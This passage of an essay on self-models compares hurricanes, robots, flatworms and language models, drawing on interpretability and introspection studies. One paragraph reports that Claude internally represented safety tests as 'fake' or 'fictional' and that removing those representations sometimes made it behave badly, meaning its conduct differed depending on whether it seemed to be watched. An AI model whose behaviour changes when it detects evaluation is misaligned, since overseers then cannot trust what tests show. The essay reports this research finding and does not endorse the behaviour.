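lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

J measures how a small change in h affects the network's final layer, at the current word and later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. Norm rescales the result, W converts it into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Because J is an average, the top words are those the state tends to make the model output at some point, not just the next word in this text.

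Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "soccer" was near the top of the list. When they replaced the "soccer" component of the activations with the "rugby" component, the model answered "rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

They then split the network's representation of each concept in two. The part the method had identified accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the representation's variance, but swapping it worked 59 per cent of the time. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, worked 5 per cent of the time. So most of what the network represents about a concept has little direct effect on what it reports.

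These states were chosen for their effect on words, so it isn't surprising that they affect the model's output. More interestingly, the model also seems to use them without writing the words. While it copied a sentence about a painting and followed an instruction to work out 3² − 2, the list showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven", although neither word appeared in the output. *J-Space*, an article on the website Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the method on an open model.

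The state that makes Claude say "soccer" is about soccer, though, not about Claude. A system can report a thought without representing it as its own. Some other findings come closer to a self-model. During safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared on the list, as if the model had detected that it was being tested. When Gurnee and colleagues removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved badly in ways it had not before, which is good evidence that the representations affected its choices. They might represent the model's own situation, or they might just as well represent the story in the prompt as made up.

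Gurnee and colleagues compare these states with the global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes some information available for speech, reasoning and control. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

### Games that reward knowing yourself

Ackerman tests whether models can act on what they know about themselves, without using self-reports. In his Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, whose record it has already seen. The aim is for the team to get as many questions right as possible.

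Suppose the model and its teammate would each get half the questions right. If the model delegates at random, the team also gets half right. If it delegates exactly the questions it would get wrong, it gets everything it keeps right and the teammate gets half of the rest, so the team scores 75 per cent.

Ackerman tested models released in 2024 and 2025 on science questions and obscure facts. He first recorded which questions each model got wrong, then checked whether it tended to delegate those. Many did, but only slightly. After he controlled for signs of difficulty such as topic and length, the strongest partial correlation between a model's earlier results and its decisions to delegate was about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. When he used a finer measure of the model's earlier uncertainty, based on the probabilities it gave each answer, the strongest correlation was nearly 0.5.

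The main rival explanation is that the models were judging which questions are hard for anyone. Ackerman asked them how many college-educated people would know each answer. These estimates, combined with features such as topic, often predicted delegation as well as the models' own earlier results did. Some features also misled the models, and several delegated questions with numerical answers more often although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did better than either member would have done alone, by 5 to 9 percentage points on two of the question sets.

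In his Second Chance Game, Ackerman told a model, truthfully or not, that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, and asked it for a different one. He didn't show it the earlier answer, so to succeed, the model had to work out what it would have said and avoid that. He compared the results with a version in which the earlier answer had merely been lost.

Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. He couldn't explain this pattern in three OpenAI models by random guessing, choosing implausible answers or adding noise. But a model might also treat the message as a hint that the obvious answer is wrong and pick the next most likely one, without representing the first answer as its own.

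### What the indicator list asks

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published the best-known checklist for consciousness in AI in 2023. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), they derived 14 indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators. In a 2025 follow-up, they set out the method more formally and argued that it can also accommodate theories on which consciousness requires more than the right computation.

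Three of the indicators bear directly on self-models. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) gives their wording from the 2023 list:

- Agency means learning from feedback and choosing outputs in pursuit of goals, especially by responding flexibly when goals compete.
- Embodiment means modelling how the system's outputs affect its later inputs, and using that model in perception or control.
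- The indicator from Graziano's attention schema theory is "a predictive model representing and enabling control over the current state of attention".

The embodiment indicator doesn't require flesh or limbs. The robot arm that learned its shape from cameras seems to meet it, since the arm uses its model to predict and control its movements. A language model's outputs also affect its later inputs, because each word it writes becomes part of the text it reads next. The forced-reply experiment suggests that some models can distinguish their own words from imposed ones, but this ability falls far short of modelling how their answers will affect the person reading them.

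There is even less evidence on attention. Models can follow an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, and Gurnee and colleagues found "thinking" and "focused" on the list as well as "orange". These words might be part of a model of attention, or they might just repeat the instruction. An experimenter could test this by altering only the representation of "focused" and checking whether the network's attention changed.

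*Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) traces another of the indicators to higher-order theories of consciousness. A system meets this indicator if it forms beliefs, acts on them and readily revises them when it monitors its own thinking. Ackerman's games test a small part of this. Even a system with every indicator might not be conscious, and *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* argues that we should remain agnostic about such a system if it works on the same principles as current AI.

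### The five questions for language models

Some states of a language model probably represent the model itself. The best candidates are what it has learned about its own dispositions and its confidence signal for an answer. It is less clear whether "itself" means the network or the assistant it has learned to play. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma detected injections best in its usual role as the assistant, and that it gave false reports when they asked it to write a story about an AI doing the same thing.

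These states can be wrong. Injecting a concept into a model can make it report that a word was intentional when it wasn't, and models often incorrectly predict which questions they can answer.

Evidence only sometimes corrects a language model's account of itself. After one injection, Claude first denied detecting anything, then unexpectedly wrote "amphitheaters" and revised its answer. But it made the correction by reading its own words, which an outsider could also have done. In the Delegate Game, some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate who had never been wrong.

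The confidence signal probably influences what models choose, because their earlier uncertainty predicts when they delegate, but that is only a correlation. A direct test would be to raise or lower the signal while keeping the question and the teammate the same, and see whether the model delegates less or more. Ackerman hasn't located the signal inside a network, so he couldn't run that test.

The answer to the fifth question, about what would happen to the system under each option, is a weak yes for some tasks. Models can learn to predict how they would behave in hypothetical situations. To delegate well, a model has to compare its own chance of being right with its teammate's, which is a comparison of two possible futures. Most of the models Ackerman tested did this too poorly for their teams to benefit.

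## What separates the cases

The table below gives the answers to the five questions for each of the main cases. "Disputed" means researchers disagree or the evidence fits more than one answer. Where the first column is marked "Disputed", the other columns show what the answers would be if the first were yes. A system with no self-model gets a no in every column, even if it has a model of something else.

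| System | Does some part stand for the system? | Can that part be wrong? | Does evidence correct it? | Does the process that selects actions read it? | Does it cover what would happen under each option? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ant colony | No | No | No | No | No |
| Household thermostat | No | No | No | No | No |
| AIXI | No | No | No | No | No |
| Watt's governor with its engine | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
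| *E. coli* | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Laptop that tracks its battery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fruit fly at a gap | Disputed | Yes | Early in life | Yes | Unknown |
| Bumblebee at a gap | Disputed | Yes | Probably | Yes | Unknown |
| Language model | Disputed | Yes | Sometimes | Probably | For some tasks |
| GPS-guided missile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the design |
| Self-AIXI | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
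| Ship with a chart | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Four-legged robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human being | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually | Yes |

The hurricane is complex and keeps itself going, but it has no self-model. Neither does the thermostat, which regulates temperature, or AIXI, which plans. The four-legged robot is far simpler than a hurricane, yet it gets a yes in every column. So a system doesn't acquire a self-model just by becoming more complex, or better at surviving or planning.

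AIXI lacks a self-model because of how Hutter designed it, but other planners can have one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that consider whole universes, each containing the agent, its way of learning, and its surroundings. If such an agent meets a similar one, it can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do.

None of the columns is about experience, so a full row of yeses doesn't make the robot conscious.

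### Changing the model and nothing else

To test whether a system uses its self-model, we change the model and keep everything else the same. In the notation of causal research, the system passes if

P(choice | do(m = m₁), b, w) ≠ P(choice | do(m = m₂), b, w)

Here m is the content of the self-model, b is the state of the system's body, and w is the state of its surroundings. "Do" means somebody sets m from outside instead of waiting for it to take that value. As with the mark on the ship's chart, the new choice should also be the one that would suit the system if the new content were true.

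We can't run this test on a hurricane, because a hurricane has no m that is separate from b. Suppose we raised the pressure at the centre of a storm from 920 to 960 hectopascals, with 1,010 outside. The drop in pressure that drives the winds would shrink from 90 to 50 hectopascals. Wind speed is roughly proportional to the square root of the drop, so the winds would slow by about a quarter. We would have weakened the storm itself without giving it a false impression of its strength.

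A robot arm on wheels can clearly use a self-model in its decisions. Suppose the arm is 50 centimetres long and has to touch a ball 48 centimetres away. It can reach straight out, which takes two seconds, or roll closer first, which takes ten. The robot picks the fastest plan that its model predicts will work, so it reaches straight out. If we change the arm length stored in the model to 45 centimetres, the model predicts that the arm will fall 3 centimetres short, and the robot rolls forward unnecessarily. If we change the stored length to 55 centimetres and place the ball 52 centimetres away, the robot reaches straight out and misses by 2 centimetres. Both mistakes are what we would expect if the robot used the false length to choose its plan.

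Planarian flatworms are a doubtful case. If a planarian is cut up, each piece regrows whatever it is missing. The biologist Michael Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) describes experiments that disturbed the voltage pattern across the worms' tissue, after which some pieces grew into worms with two heads or none. When the experimenters cut these worms again without further disturbing the voltages, the pieces still grew the wrong number of heads, although their genes were normal. Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues reported in 2017 that some treated worms could produce two-headed worms when cut even though they looked normal themselves. Something other than the visible body had changed, and it affected what the pieces grew later.

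Levin regards this as rewriting a memory of the shape the body should have. The memory might still not be a self-model, because it seems to be a target rather than a description. If you set a thermostat to 25°C in a room at 20°C, the setting isn't an incorrect reading of the room's temperature. Similarly, a two-headed pattern stored in a one-headed worm isn't an incorrect description of the worm, and it doesn't change to match the worm's single head.

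But a regulator can't use a target unless something also registers the current state. Salamander cells regrow a lost limb and stop when it is complete. Levin and his colleagues made tadpoles with eyes, nostrils and jaws in the wrong places, and most still became largely normal frogs. The organs took unusual paths, sometimes overshot and came back, and stopped in roughly the right positions. Whatever registers where the eye is now could be a small self-model, but Levin considers how the cells measure the body's current shape an open question.

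If biologists found the signal, they could try to alter it in a finished limb so that it indicated a missing hand. If the cells then grew a second hand, and nothing else, that would be good evidence for a self-model. It wouldn't show that the cells compare possible shapes before they build one.

### Agents that don't model themselves

AI researchers have a related test in which the experimenter changes the world instead of the model. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

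Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse can head either way, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips in the opposite direction. Its chances of getting the cheese are

heading right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

heading left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3

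So the mouse should head right. Now suppose the experimenters make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three quarters of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned this from repeated trials will head left. It has changed its behaviour because its actions now have different effects, so it counts as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues also check that the system adapts in order to bring about the result. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it ended up, the mouse would have no reason to respond to changes in the ice or the cheese. The same method can identify what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

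A hurricane fails this test too. If its winds stopped evaporating seawater, they would soon die down, but a given difference in pressure would still push the air just as hard. The weakening wouldn't count as adapting, because the definition requires a change in the rule, here the one linking wind strength to pressure.

A system can meet the definition without a self-model. The mouse, for example, might repeat whichever move has brought it more cheese. AIXI also qualifies, because it would act differently if its actions had different effects and its observations had revealed this. Kenton and colleagues contrast their definition with the AI researcher Richard Ngo's description of goal-directed systems, which includes self-awareness and planning. They note that Ngo has in mind a much stronger sense of agency.

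A system can also use a self-model without being an agent by this definition. Suppose a robot arm has learned its shape and no longer updates its model. If someone rewired its motors so that every joint turned the wrong way, the arm would keep sending the same commands. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about most AI systems that learn from rewards, which stop adapting when their training ends. A thermostat would likewise keep switching on a heater that had started to cool the room.

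Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater. An AI system together with its training process is an agent for the same reason. Whether something is an agent therefore depends on what we include in the system, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher's choice of variables can affect whether their method finds an agent. A similar problem arises with self-models, since Watt's governor has a candidate for one only if we count the engine as part of the same machine.

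### Levin's continuum

Levin thinks it is hopeless to look for a sharp line between real cognition and "just physics". One of his arguments is that evolution never produced parents without true preferences whose offspring suddenly had them, and that every human being began as a single cell. In an interview with Thought Economics, he says that a continuum should therefore be the default assumption, and that anyone who believes in sharp categories has to argue for them.

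He also argues from engineering that people can already build hybrids of living cells and machines in any proportion. If a human brain with a few electronic parts has real goals and a robot with a few brain cells doesn't, someone has to say what percentage of living tissue makes the difference, and no percentage seems convincing.

So he proposes that we find a system's place on the continuum by experiment. We try different ways of predicting and controlling it, and see which works best for the least effort and knowledge. He calls this the system's persuadability, and describes the approach as a variant of Dennett's intentional stance. *Ensoul* (2023) gives examples along the scale. At one end are systems we can control only by manipulating their parts one by one. We can control a thermostat just by changing its setting, train a dog with treats, and, at the far end, give a person good reasons.

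Levin's example is a pigeon that has to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. Controlling its neurons one by one would be far beyond present technology, but people can train the pigeon without knowing how its brain works. By contrast, supposing that a thermos flask knows whether to keep a drink hot or cold doesn't help anyone predict its behaviour.

By this method, a hurricane belongs near the thermos, because meteorologists predict storms with physics and do not need to attribute beliefs to them. Evidence of learning would move it up the scale. Suppose experimenters repeatedly shone a harmless light on a storm just before it crossed cold water. If the storm later began to weaken or turn at the light alone, it would have learned an association, and the tools of behavioural science would be useful in forecasting.

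Levin thinks such tools have already had surprising successes with simple systems. In the same interview, he says that bubble sort, a procedure of about six lines of code for putting a list in order, shows something like delayed gratification, although nobody wrote that into the code. The finding may well be useful, but it is about behaviour. A list can become less ordered for a while before it becomes more ordered without representing the outcome or itself, whereas a child who waits for a second marshmallow may be imagining herself with two.

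Being persuadable is also different from using a self-model. A dog can learn to fetch for treats without consulting a model of itself. False satellite signals can redirect a missile because it has such a model. Still, if deceiving a system about itself is an efficient way to redirect it, and its new behaviour fits the deception, it probably uses a self-model.

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies Levin's outlook to AI and recommends measuring which abilities a system has, when they appear and how stable they are, instead of asking whether it is a mind. The table above is a rough profile of this kind for one group of abilities.

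### Bennett's hierarchy

Other researchers accept that minds develop in stages but think one stage matters more than the rest. Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024), in *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, arrange things in six:

| Stage | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: the thing is inert | Rock |
| 1 | Fixed responses from natural selection | Single-celled protozoan |
| 2 | Learning | Nematode worm |
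| 3 | First-order self | Housefly |
| 4 | Second-order self | Cat |
| 5 | Third-order self | Human being |

A first-order self lets an organism distinguish what it caused from what merely happened. Michael Timothy Bennett and his co-authors use an example to explain why this matters. Bob has only seen Alice wear a raincoat when it was raining. If he wants rain and learns only from this correlation, he might force Alice to put on her raincoat. To avoid this mistake, he has to treat "Alice is wearing a raincoat because of me" as a different event from "Alice chose to wear a raincoat". If he finds what all the events he causes have in common and other events lack, he has a representation of himself as a cause.

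A second-order self is an organism's prediction of how another organism sees it. A raven that knows another raven is watching may pretend to hide food in one place, then move it when nobody is looking. A third-order self repeats the step, so that the organism is aware of being aware. Bennett and his co-authors think Australian magpies, as well as people, may have a third-order self.

A self-model can also include a second-order self, a model of how one looks to others. The robot that works out its own shape has no such model. The raven's behaviour is weaker evidence of one than it seems, because the bird may only have learned that food hidden in front of others tends to disappear.

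Bennett and colleagues also draw a line at the first-order self. They hold that experience, at least for something that has it, begins there, and they describe a "very clear delineation between conscious and not". This is hard to reconcile with their claim that experience is a continuum rather than a switch.

Their classification of the nematode is also doubtful. They put it below the line because it searches for food randomly, which Deane also counts against it. But they identify the first-order self with the ability to separate the effects of one's own movements from other changes, and the worm does a simple version of this when it suppresses its own reflexes as it moves. If that counts, the worm belongs with the housefly. If it doesn't, they need to say how much more the fly can do. Biologists could investigate this by changing how an animal's movements affect what it senses. If flies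 could learn the new relation and worms couldn't, that would support their line. If worms could partly learn it, the difference would look more gradual.

The hierarchy also doesn't settle whether robots have experience. The four-legged robot predicts the effects of its own movements, but Bennett and his co-authors would probably deny that it has experience. They argue that information gets its meaning for an organism from the drive to stay alive, and that information in a computer has lost its connection with that drive.

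### The case for a boundary

Some researchers define agency strictly enough to exclude simple systems. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) places the thermostat below its minimum for an agent because a thermostat holds a target temperature and little else. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves genuine agency for systems that deliberate with a model, and treats thermostats, cells and memories as agents only in a broad, metaphorical sense. These definitions may be useful, but a definition can't show that a gap between agents and simpler systems exists in nature.

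*Systems Explaining Systems* (2026) goes further, arguing that a learning system undergoes a "qualitative transition" when it starts to take in the activity of its own parts as well as signals from outside, and that this transition is the basis of consciousness. But in the paper's own account, the system learns the same way as before and only has a new source of input. A program that learned to predict a laptop's temperature from its processor's activity would seem to qualify, and few people would call it conscious.

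The best argument for a boundary is that a system can begin using its self-model suddenly. In Ismael's example of a ship whose navigators' decisions never reach the helm, the crew could connect the navigators to the helm in a moment. Moving the ship's mark on the chart would change its course only after they did so. For the capacity to use a self-model in decisions, the ship is a counterexample to Levin's claim that nobody has shown transitions in cognitive capacity to be sudden compared with the lifetime of the system.

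It also shows why he is partly right. Suppose that the crew install a device that mixes two headings, one from a light sensor and one from the chart:

heading = (1 − k) × sensor's heading + k × chart's heading

If someone moves the mark so that the chart's heading changes by 40°, the ship's heading changes by 40k degrees, which is 0° when k is 0, 4° when k is 0.1 and 40° when k is 1. No influence differs in kind from some influence, but values of k above 0 differ from each other only in degree. A ship with k at 0.01 uses its self-model, though hardly enough to matter. The hurricane has no chart to connect, so it doesn't belong at the bottom of this scale with a very small k.

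Real differences of this sort can evolve gradually. Even if a lineage took a million years to acquire a self-model, its first members would have had none. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes Dennett's "tower" of ways to generate and test possibilities. Evolution tests mutations, animals that learn from rewards test actions, and animals with predictive models can test actions in their heads. People can also learn from one another's culture. Each ability could evolve by small steps and still work differently from the one before.

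Whether there is an important boundary depends on whether the abilities in the table occur together. Having a self-model that can be wrong, correcting it with evidence and using it to compare options might appear only together, because each is of little use without the others. In that case, we would expect to find few systems with only some of the abilities. If Levin is right, the abilities should appear separately, in different orders and in small amounts.

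The cases so far look more like what Levin would expect. The laptop reads its self-model but compares nothing, and fruit flies apparently stop correcting theirs after a few days. But engineers built many of these systems for particular purposes, so they are poor evidence about how self-models develop by themselves. Watching a robot learn would be a better test. Researchers could save copies of its network throughout training, load the same false arm length into every copy that had a readable one, and measure how far the robot's choices shifted. They could also check when it began to correct the error and use the corrected length in new tasks. The results would favour a boundary if all three effects appeared at about the same point in training, and did so again in robots of other designs, but a continuum if they appeared one by one and grew slowly.
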